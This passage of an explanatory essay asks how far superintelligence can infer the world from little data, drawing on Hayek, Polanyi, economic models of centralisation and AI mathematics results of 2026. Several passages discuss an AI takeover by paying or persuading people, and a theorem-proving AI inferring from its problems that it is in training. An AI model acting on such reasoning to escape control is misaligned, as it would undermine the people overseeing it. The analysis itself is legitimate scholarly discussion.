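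He accepts that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If "yes" has probability p, then a "yes" eliminates 1 − p and a "no" eliminates p, so the expected amount eliminated is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Even within this limit, twenty well-chosen bits could reduce a million equally likely theories to one, and three webcam frames contain millions of bits. But the limit doesn't establish whether those bits have anything to do with gravity.

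In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that the first few frames of a video of a falling apple would teach a system a lot. Two images of a slightly rotated apple could reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. Returns then diminish quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. More pixels don't help if they are uninformative, as in a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on.

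A falling apple is poor evidence even for Newton's theory that all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other. At half a metre apart, the pull between them is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century. A webcam shows only that things accelerate downwards. That fits Newton's theory only if there is an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It also fits a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls on everything with a constant force.

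The spaceship theory helps Yudkowsky a little. Einstein's own route to general relativity began with the thought that gravity and acceleration are hard to tell apart, so a system that took the spaceship seriously might be on its way there. But thinking of relativity is different from having evidence for it. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two theories as

P(relativity | frames) ÷ P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | relativity) ÷ P(frames | Newton)] × [P(relativity) ÷ P(Newton)]

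No webcam is precise enough to show where the two theories differ, so the ratio in the first square brackets is almost exactly 1. However many frames the system saw, the odds would stay where they were before it saw the apple. Evidence that distinguished the theories came from centuries of telescope records of Mercury and from photographs taken during an eclipse, which showed starlight near the sun bending by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

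Readers who defended Yudkowsky focused on how likely each theory is before any data comes in. His ideal reasoner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every hypothesis that a computer could calculate and gives shorter ones more weight. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory that takes 20 more bits to state begins about a million times less likely. Einstein's equations are very compact for someone who already knows the geometry they use, though Newton's law looks simpler to people. One reader added that even if relativity is the simpler law, a program that calculates a falling apple may be shorter if it uses Newton's. titotal replied that relativity looks natural only to someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, which a system with three frames doesn't.

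Other readers looked for more information in the picture. Shadows show where the light comes from, water drops on the apple bend the light, and studying light might lead to electromagnetism and then to relativity. titotal objected that a webcam records only three broad colour channels, from which nobody could reconstruct a spectrum. Some readers argued that very few possible laws of physics would produce apples, cameras and AI systems, so the picture's existence is evidence about those laws. titotal had already answered this in the post, where the illustrations of the apple and the grass were both computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity.

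Yudkowsky's claim holds up if it means only that a superintelligence would have relativity on a long list of candidates. Mathematicians had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it, without observing falling objects. A system that already had the theory in mind would also know which measurement to ask for, and observing one eclipse might then be enough, but it would still need a telescope. Even the scientists in Yudkowsky's story could not choose between their two theories until the second grid arrived.

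### Short laws and long lists of facts

The laws of nature are the easiest facts to deduce because they are short. One reader of titotal's post pointed out that to explain the picture, a system must also infer that there is a camera, that an apple is in front of it and that both are on a planet of a certain size. These facts take more bits to state than the law of gravity.

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a general version of this point in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* A short program can list all the numbers between 0 and 1, but writing out a single typical one takes infinitely many digits. He applies the idea to gravity in a passage quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). A few equations specify all the solutions of Einstein's theory, but specifying a particular one takes vast amounts of data about its starting conditions.

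A complete theory also has to say where in the world the observer is. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that theories that include more and more universes eventually lose all predictive power. If everything happens somewhere, the theory doesn't tell an observer what to expect here. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises his remedy as minimising the length of the theory plus the length of the description that locates the observer. Local knowledge belongs largely to that description.

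That second part might seem small. A commenter on *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe might fit into a few thousand bits, and that fewer than 70 more would pick out the Earth and a year in its history. The second figure is too low, since it takes about 108 bits just to pick one cubic light-year out of the observable universe, but even the corrected number is tiny.

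The same commenter explains that this doesn't help because nobody could run the program. Working out the history of the universe would take far too much computation. Shorter descriptions generally take more computation to use and longer ones less, so practical systems use much more data to reduce computation. Language models became useful only when developers trained them on hundreds of gigabytes of text. A system also can't use a 108-bit address without knowing what those bits are.

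Chaotic systems such as the weather cause a related difficulty. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer with limited computing power cannot predict such a system's exact state far ahead, but can still learn how often it will be in each kind of state. An AI might therefore work out that 5% of pallets get damp in a rainy month but be unable to tell whether rain got in on Tuesday.

With good background knowledge, astronomers can infer a lot from a star's light. They can work out what the star is made of, and detect a planet from a slight, regular dimming, but they don't know where the islands are on any of the planets found this way. As titotal observed, even these inferences depend on experiments on Earth, which established what each pattern of light means.

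### A mind that knows only mathematics

Some people have suggested limiting very powerful AI systems to problems in pure mathematics. *Deriving Our World From Small Datasets* describes one that studies only prime numbers and discusses whether it might still learn about the physical world. Some cicadas, for example, have life cycles that last a prime number of years. A commenter replies that the primes are the same whether or not a planet has cicadas. By Bayes' rule, studying the primes therefore can't raise the probability that cicadas exist.

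People, however, choose which problems a system gets, and their choice may reveal something about the world. In September 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what a system that only proves theorems would be like. A reader commenting on the published dialogue asked whether a superintelligence might wonder where its theorems came from and why it was given those particular ones. It might conclude from the selection that it was an AI system in training on a planet like Earth.

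By Bayes' rule, a system can learn about the world from which mathematical problems it is given. Suppose it is asked how tightly balls can be packed in three dimensions. The answer is the same in every world, but if beings who live in three dimensions would ask the question ten times as often as other beings would, then receiving it multiplies the odds that the questioner lives in three dimensions by ten. This information comes from the fact that someone asked, so the list of problems works as an indirect report from people. It could reveal what interests them and perhaps how they count, but not which of their pallets are damp, unless the choice of problems depended on that.

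Someone replied in the thread that this all depends on how capable the system is and how its developers built it. A system might become far better than people at proving theorems without ever generalising beyond them. The person who replied also assumed that people would pose traditional mathematics, not real-world calculations in mathematical form. A problem about the best route for a forklift, for instance, could contain the warehouse's floor plan.

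In their dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what science needs beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky said that a scientist has to make up hypotheses about the real world and, on many views of science, design experiments that distinguish between them. Ngo saw a range from physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics to people moving around in bodies. He suggested that an AI scientist might learn from something close to a file of results from a particle collider, which is very different from live video and audio. Such a file contains measurements that no person had to make by eye, so an AI could use it to do a good deal of physics without anyone describing the world to it, though the file would cover only what the collider measures.

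In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposes a way to separate the ability to learn from knowledge of the world, using minimum description length (MDL). An advanced AI system rewrites another to be as small as possible while still able to learn well when taught. It leaves out anything bulky that is easy to teach again, such as vocabulary. The new system could not recover vocabulary by guessing. Drexler asks whether its guesses would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language.

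He expects such a learner to keep parts of mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science. It would lose most of biology, which depends on how life happened to evolve, and the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. A system would therefore need to be told more than local facts, because much general knowledge also depends on numbers that somebody had to measure, although every laboratory can then use the same measurement.

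Drexler admits that it can be extremely hard to judge what a capable system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world, and that tasks may carry information about things that seem unrelated. For example, someone who asks for an aircraft design has to specify air density and the strength of gravity, which reveals something about the planet.

### Designing things without trying them out

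In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that the need to test designs will hold back even very intelligent machines. He says that product designers have always had to try out ideas, fail and make changes. In his view, "No amount of superintelligence will ever be sufficient to simulate" how material objects behave in real conditions.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since simulation already replaces many physical trials. Drexler describes an engineering system in which one component proposes designs and another tests them in simulation, repeating until a design meets the requirements. Fukuyama's own hobby of making furniture is another counterexample. In an August 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he recalls drawing his furniture on a computer before building it in wood. He also designed an entire Georgian-style house in software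 that could show how early-morning light in midsummer would fall on a piece of furniture.

Simulation works well here because the laws of light are well known and the designer supplies the shape of the room. The stuck bolt in Fukuyama's example is much harder to simulate. Too much force strips the bolt and too little doesn't move it, and he says a good mechanic knows the right amount by feel. The right amount depends on rust and wear in that particular bolt, which no design file records. A simulation can calculate what would happen for any amount of rust, but something has to measure the rust first.

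A good simulator reduces the number of trials an engineer needs, sometimes to very few. The trials that remain are those that depend on facts nobody has measured. Fukuyama accepts in the interview that developers are building "world models" to help machines deal with physical surroundings, but he still expects this to be the slow part. Even if he is right, some trials don't need a mechanic. A motorised wrench with a force sensor can increase the force gradually and record when the bolt starts to turn.

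## Economic theory of local and tacit knowledge

Local facts, such as the rust on one particular bolt, were central to an old dispute in economics about whether a planning board could run a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that it could not, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real market prices for them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a well-informed board could set prices itself. Hayek answered them in his 1945 essay, which people now apply to AI.

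### Hayek's "man on the spot"

Hayek argues that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if someone knew every resource, every technique and everything people want, but nobody does. That information is scattered among separate people in pieces that are often incomplete or contradictory. For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent's knowledge is almost entirely about which opportunities are open that week.

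These facts also keep changing. Hayek says that economic problems arise only because of change, and that a factory stays open because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. Statistics don't solve this, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. A table might show 40 tonnes of flour in a region but not that one bakery's sacks got wet last night. Hayek concludes that a planner would have to leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot".

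The man on the spot, however, doesn't know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek argues that he can learn what he needs from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise without knowing why. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

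Most of Hayek's examples are things a person could report in one sentence, but tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. Polanyi summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell."

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi gives the physics of staying on a bicycle. A rider moving at speed v who tips to one side by an angle a has to steer toward that side, along a curve with a radius proportional to v² ÷ a. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thinks that people rely on many small cues while attending to something else, and that attending to the cues can ruin the performance, so a pianist who concentrates on her fingers may be unable to play.

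Recognising a face works in a similar way. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi describes a British police file of 550 facial features from which witnesses assembled a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

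Polanyi's claim is about telling, so it leaves open other ways of passing on knowledge. He says pupils acquire a skill by discovering for themselves what the teacher could not tell them. Medical students learn to read lung X-rays through weeks of practice, and scientists often pick up laboratory skills by working beside someone who already has them. Similarly, a neural network can learn to recognize faces from labelled photographs without being given a list of features. The Fuchs case also suggests that a richer recording can capture what a poorer one leaves out.

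### Three ways to read the argument

People who cite Hayek against central control by AI can mean quite different things.

They may mean that there is too much information for anyone to process. Lange understood the problem this way, and later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He thought an electronic computer could solve the equations in under half a second. If he was right about the problem, faster computers will keep making it smaller. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) also points out, in its summary of Hayek, that a centre that collects everything may still react too late.

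They may instead mean that people cannot put the knowledge into words. Hayek moved towards this view in a 1968 lecture, translated in 2002 as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He said that much of what people contribute is an ability to detect certain conditions, rather than skill they could describe to a government agency. A faster computer does not help with that, but a camera might, because it doesn't depend on anyone's description.

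The lecture's main claim is that some knowledge would not come to light without competition. Hayek thinks markets, like races, are useful because nobody knows the outcome beforehand. For example, no one knows whether a street will support a second bakery at $6 a loaf until somebody opens one. Computers and cameras can't collect that fact in advance, but neither can a human entrepreneur. This reading therefore shows a need for trials and willing customers, but doesn't establish who has to run the trials.

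Simulations can test the first reading much more easily than the third. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares one central planner with several independent ones. The planner sees only a noisy signal of demand, but a true demand exists in the simulation from the start, so, as the paper acknowledges, this is not yet a problem of discovery.

Hayek conceded in his lecture that a society could produce more if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were gathered in one place and entered into a computer, but he thought no known method could achieve this. The economist Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed the situation, even if Hayek was right about decentralisation.

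### A headquarters and two cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) builds the first two readings into a model of a company. It starts from a theory of ownership that economists developed in the 1980s. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so people decide how much effort to make partly by what they would get if cooperation later broke down. Someone who owns the equipment would get more in that case.

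The model has a headquarters and two café managers, and it runs in three steps:

1. The parties agree on who owns the cafés.
2. Each makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. They divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join.

The managers can work together only through headquarters. The averaging therefore weights what a manager's effort adds by 1/3 when all three cooperate, by 1/6 when she works only with headquarters, and by 1/2 when she works on her own.

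Two numbers determine the result. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable her effort is when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The autonomy parameter, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could realise without headquarters.

Suppose that an extra hour of effort adds $12 when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café is available. Let α be 0.25, so the hour adds $3 if she is on her own, and let λ be 2, so it adds $24 when headquarters controls both cafés. The value of full cooperation is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains of her reward for the hour is:

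- **The managers own the cafés.** She gets 12 ÷ 6 + 3 ÷ 2 = $3.50.
- **Headquarters owns the cafés, and the knowledge stays in the managers' heads.** If only one manager cooperates, headquarters can't make use of the other café, because it lacks the knowledge to run it. There is no coordination gain, and with no café of her own she has no fallback. She gets 12 ÷ 6 = $2.
- **Headquarters owns the cafés, and the knowledge is codified.** Headquarters can now run the second café without its manager, so the gain returns. She gets 24 ÷ 6 = $4.

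As long as the knowledge is in the managers' heads, the managers should own the cafés, no matter how large λ is. They work harder as owners, and headquarters has the same incentives either way. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

Codification changes the answer. Headquarters should own the cafés if λ ÷ 6 is greater than 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2, which simplifies to

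λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.25, the threshold is 1.75. A multiplier of 2 exceeds it, but a multiplier of 1.5 would reduce the manager's reward under headquarters to $3, below the $3.50 she gets as an owner. Central ownership could still be better overall in that case, because it also makes headquarters work harder.

Cheaper processing has a separate effect. Suppose that there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them at a time. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

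λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)].

For a chain of 100 cafés with α still at 0.25, the threshold is about 6.3 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés and about 1.3 if it can handle all 100. With λ at 2, headquarters should take control once it can handle 63 cafés.

Both managers remain after control moves, and their effort still adds value. The model therefore predicts who will own things and give orders, but not whether the company can do without people in its cafés. It also treats codification as a one-time transfer, but neighbourhood tastes change, so somebody or something has to keep collecting information about them.

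### Cookies, superstores and the evidence so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best example is from the 1980s, long before modern AI. The American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. The shops still had managers, whose job was to carry out the system's instructions.

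Walmart did something similar on a larger scale. In 1987 it connected every store to its headquarters by satellite, so head office could see each product's sales in real time. By 1991 a computer system was generating replenishment orders for each store, and central managers chose what each store stocked. Knowing about surplus stock gave Hayek's shopkeeper an advantage, and Walmart's head office got much of that knowledge from the tills.

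The broader evidence is less direct. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, and the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Companies that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger. These trends fit the model, but large chains have other advantages, such as bulk buying, and market share doesn't show who makes the decisions inside a company. The trends are also mostly older than language models, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also mention an AI-run shop that lost money.

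Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also see limits to centralisation, although they expect people's advantages over machines to shrink as AI improves. Machines do badly on rare cases with little data, and people still fold laundry and read faces more reliably.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb disagrees about which way the knowledge will move. Goldfarb points out that in a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work is already written down in the franchise manual. If AI codifies headquarters' knowledge, a café owner may no longer need the chain, because she could forecast demand and manage stock with tools that only large companies used to have. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly and sees no specific reason in the paper why it would not.

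The model allows for this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that AI can favour decentralisation if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, although they still expect centralisation when λ is high and α is low. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of knowledge AI codifies faster, and the evidence from retail doesn't settle it. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" about drawing conclusions on Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm. A chain that can direct its own cafés still buys flour at a market price, and so relies on knowledge it does not have.

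### A bank manager and a nervous borrower

The Cosmos Institute runs fellowships for people building AI. Its essay *AI won't fix central planning* argues that less knowledge can be codified than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest. It describes a bank manager whose client, a local business owner, asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since earlier meetings. She takes in these cues all at once and could not list them.

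The essay itself raises the objection that a bank could train a model on video, audio and body measurements. The model would not need the manager's experience as long as it gave the same answers. People once treated driving as a clear case of tacit knowledge, but there are now very capable self-driving cars.

The Cosmos Institute answers that driving is physically constrained, whereas the manager is interpreting another person's intentions. Her reputation is at stake, how she asks questions affects the conversation, and she knows the town. Someone also has to decide what to record. A dataset might include the transcript and whether the client repaid, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. The essay concludes that a trained system "can never fully escape human judgment".

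Knowing the town matters because it brings in facts that no recording of the meeting would contain, such as that the client's biggest customer is about to close, though the bank might learn them in some other way. People do have to choose what to record, but they could do that once, when they set up the system, rather than at every meeting. This would require far fewer people than keeping a skilled manager at each branch.

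The bank could test whether the manager perceives something that a model can't. It could have both predict from the same meetings which clients will repay, and count each one's mistakes. The essay offers no such comparison. If the model did as well, the bank would have little reason to care that it reached its predictions differently. The model would still need cameras in the room and a history of past loans, and the first such history would come from meetings that human managers held.

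The essay also does not distinguish local knowledge from tacit knowledge. One of its examples is a farmer who knows that a field drains poorly in its south-east corner. This knowledge is local but not tacit, because the farmer can state it fully in a sentence. A moisture probe could also detect the poor drainage.

The essay's other main argument is that markets create knowledge. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. The essay argues that Sony could not have arrived at the Walkman by asking more people about their preferences, however many answers it collected. That is plausible, but Morita's idea began with something he saw, and he found out he was right by selling the product. An AI system that could observe people at the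 beach and had access to a factory might do both, but it would still need customers to find out whether it was right.

### Would superior intelligence make up for missing knowledge?

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra, applied Hayek to AI in his 2023 newsletter essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thinks chess has misled people about intelligence. Both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple, so more computing power always helps. In most other work, a system needs knowledge as well as computing power.

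Lee imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Another 180 would not give her superhuman understanding, because they mostly repeat what she has already read. To get further, she has to do research, as Thomas Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament. Lee thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world are making a mistake similar to that of socialists, who pictured the economy as a giant chessboard. Much of the knowledge a superintelligence would need is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations.

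He also predicted that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks, once it reached the limits of what people know. That has not happened in mathematics, where models now solve long-standing problems on their own. But for Lee's purposes mathematics is like chess, because a proof doesn't depend on facts that someone else is keeping private.

Lee was criticising *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who told him in an interview that a cleverer designer might need fewer trials. It could choose a design that works whatever the value of an uncertain quantity, rather than measure that quantity precisely, much as Lego bricks click into place without measurement. This is a good reply where such designs exist, but it doesn't help a system find out which machine is idle.

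In the comments on Understanding AI, one reader objected that, contrary to Fukuyama's view, enough computing power could in principle replace physical tests with simulation. Lee answered that a supplier might give inaccurate specifications for a part, so the simulated rocket would differ from the real one. The reader replied that engineers already get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without watching prototypes collapse, and that an AI could inspect the part. Such an inspection would still be an observation, though not one made by a person.

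Another reader suggested that an AI system could pay or persuade people to act for it. Lee thought this would be slow, because the important information is scattered through an organisation and some of it is tacit. Employees who kept getting oddly specific questions from a stranger would also become suspicious. Their suspicion would hinder an AI system trying to take over the world, but a company's own AI system could question the staff with management's approval.

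In his essay, Lee mainly argues against the idea of a single AI system that knows everything. He expects rocket companies to have the best AI for designing rockets and chip companies the best for designing chips. AI systems in different organisations could then hold much of the scattered knowledge themselves. Lee also thinks that building and testing things will need a lot of human help, but that is a separate claim about physical work, and robots could reduce that need.

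In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry that governments and companies will stop caring about people once they no longer need workers. This could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that could replace all human labour. They call tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance" and define it broadly, as whatever is visible to some individual but not to society as a whole. For example, a superintelligent corporation might miss that people on a street want a coffee shop, while a resident keeps hearing about it from the neighbours.

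They concede that a central system could try to collect all this. It would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", a spy in every café and perhaps a probe in every brain. They expect people to resist, as people have often resisted government surveillance. The barrier they describe is therefore largely political, and it is lower for facts that don't involve watching anyone, since few people would object to a thermometer in an oven.

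Their remedy is to give each person an AI system trained on that person's knowledge. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites their work and makes a similar argument. It says that chess and mathematics contain no hidden knowledge, but that elsewhere "intelligence alone is not enough", because what chefs and shopkeepers know is local and constantly changing. Thinking Machines therefore wants organisations to train models on what their own people know. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it builds tools for customising models.

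Under both plans, a model that captures what a chef knows has codified it, and in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms the knowledge can then be transferred to someone else. If the restaurant owns the model, the chef's once-tacit knowledge no longer gives her the advantage that was supposed to keep her relevant. Owning the model would protect her, as would learning new things faster than it does.

### Why the observers would have to be people

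Hayek's argument supports a need for many observers, but does not require them to be human. Good decisions depend on up-to-date facts from many places, so a central system must either have something in each place to report them or leave the decisions to whoever is there. Hayek wrote about people because in 1945 there was hardly any other way to notice an idle machine and report it.

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) separates where information is from where someone processes it. The information behind a group's decision is nearly always spread out, but the processing can be central. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and one auctioneer works out who won. A bakery chain with a temperature probe in every oven has equally scattered information, but nobody has to observe the ovens. Machines can also make decisions locally without people.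 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mars rovers, which have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

An AI system can use the price system Hayek described. A text-only model with a price feed can learn that tin has become scarce without knowing that a mine has closed, just as a human buyer can. But the price rose only because someone or something closer to the mine acted on the news.

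The conclusion that people must be the observers requires a premise beyond Hayek's argument. One possible premise is that no instrument can detect the fact in question, as the Cosmos Institute believes about the borrower. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a borrower's manner and an oven's temperature. Another is that the law or public resistance keeps instruments out, in which case the need for human observers lasts as long as the law or the resistance does. A third is that a person is cheaper than an instrument, because a baker already standing at the oven can report on it at almost no cost.

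The addition that is hardest to answer concerns what people want. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". *AI and Economic Calculation*, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that computers can't discover what trade-offs people would make without "humans in the loop" to supply their preferences. An economy that serves people does have to get this information from them in some form, but they don't have to put it into words or work for anyone. When a customer buys a rye loaf instead of a white one, the till records the choice. To learn whether the customer would have preferred a loaf that no one has baked yet, a person or a system has to bake it and put it on the shelf.

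## What AI systems for mathematics and games have needed from people

AI systems have done extremely well at chess and mathematics, which don't depend on the scattered local facts Hayek described. People still had to give each system something, and what they gave has changed a lot since 2017.

### From the rules of chess to olympiad geometry

In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It began its training in each game with random moves. A search program looked ahead from each position, and a neural network learned to predict which moves the search would select and who would win. The improved network then guided the search in later games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

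AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game and a way to represent the board. They also chose the search method and the network's structure, and decided that very long games would count as draws. They gave it no human games, opening book or piece values. AlphaZero therefore shows that a formal-only system can surpass people without reading anything they wrote. But it could play millions of games without a physical board because the rules of chess specify exactly what each move leads to and who has won, and nobody has equally complete rules for how dough behaves.

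AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, did something similar with proofs. It combined a language model with a deduction program that applies fixed rules of geometry. To make training data, the researchers had a computer generate random diagrams, list everything that followed from them, and trace each conclusion back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. Some conclusions depended on a point or line that the theorem did not mention, and the language model learned from these cases to suggest useful additions to a diagram. The system trained on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average for a gold medallist.

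People supplied the rules of deduction and the ways of constructing diagrams, and they translated each problem into a formal language. The model solved geometry problems without learning from human proofs or pictures.

### Open problems solved in 2026

A different kind of system solved major open problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026), in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, reported a result on a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? Mathematicians had long believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed δ can be 0.014. OpenAI's staff had chosen a collection of Erdős's problems as a test, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a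 paper explaining it.

People don't always choose the exact question that an AI system works on. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the zeros of a particular function. The attempt failed, but along the way Claude improved, without being asked, a longstanding result about what fraction of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis found with AI followed in November.

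In October, Anthropic's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to determine whether any assignment satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that for some fixed c above zero, no method can always finish within 2^(cn) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough. The method also counts the assignments that satisfy every condition.

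A research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean version, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed proof. People therefore contributed to the discovery itself mostly indirectly, through the hypothesis, the earlier mathematics and the checking software.

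OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication needed similar contributions from people. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a large matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, while many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

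OpenAI's model proved in October that 9/4 is achievable, and in November that no lower value is. Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs of the October result. The matrix problem was one of many that OpenAI gave the model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports a total of about 4,000. The average published result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

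| System | Rules or axioms from people | Training data | Question | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of each game | Its own games | How to win | The rules |
| AlphaGeometry | Rules of deduction and of constructing diagrams | Computer-generated proofs | 30 olympiad problems, translated by people | The deduction program |
| Claude on 3-SAT | Lean's axioms | Human writing | A hypothesis from 1999 | Lean |
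| OpenAI's model on matrices | Lean's axioms | Human writing | An open problem dating from the 1960s | Lean, plus human proofs of the October result |

None of these systems needed people to observe physical objects for them, as one would expect, since theorems hold regardless of the state of the world.

### Provers that learned from human writing

The models that produced the results of 2026 were not formal-only systems, although people sometimes take those results as evidence of what a mind could do with mathematics alone. OpenAI stresses that the model behind the May result was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. Claude's behaviour also shows traces of what it had read. Anthropic writes in its post about the Riemann hypothesis that Claude was sceptical of its own finding and needed some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its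 training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are, which are facts that no theorem contains.

Human writing also supplied mathematical techniques. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew the tools in the May proof well, but their usefulness for a question about points on a plane was a surprise. The 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works on subjects from tensor networks to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A formal-only system would have had to reinvent whatever it needed from this literature, unless its developers supplied a formal version.

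It is unclear how much worse such a system would do. In Go, human examples turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero, a direct predecessor of AlphaZero, learned only from its own games and won 100 to 0 against an earlier version that had started from human games. But every game of Go ends with a winner, so the program can learn from the result whether it played well. A prover can generate true statements forever, and a proof checker cannot identify which ones are worth proving. A general model learns from the record human mathematicians have left of what they found interesting. A good way to measure the difference would be to train two provers with equal computing power, one on formal mathematics alone and the other on human writing as well.

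AI systems have done mathematics at the highest level without observing anything while they worked. The leading models of 2026 usually learn from images as well as text, so AlphaGeometry, which did not learn from images, is clearer evidence that a system doesn't need to have seen anything beforehand either. But the problems it solved were much easier than the ones those models have solved.

### Physics with the numbers filled in

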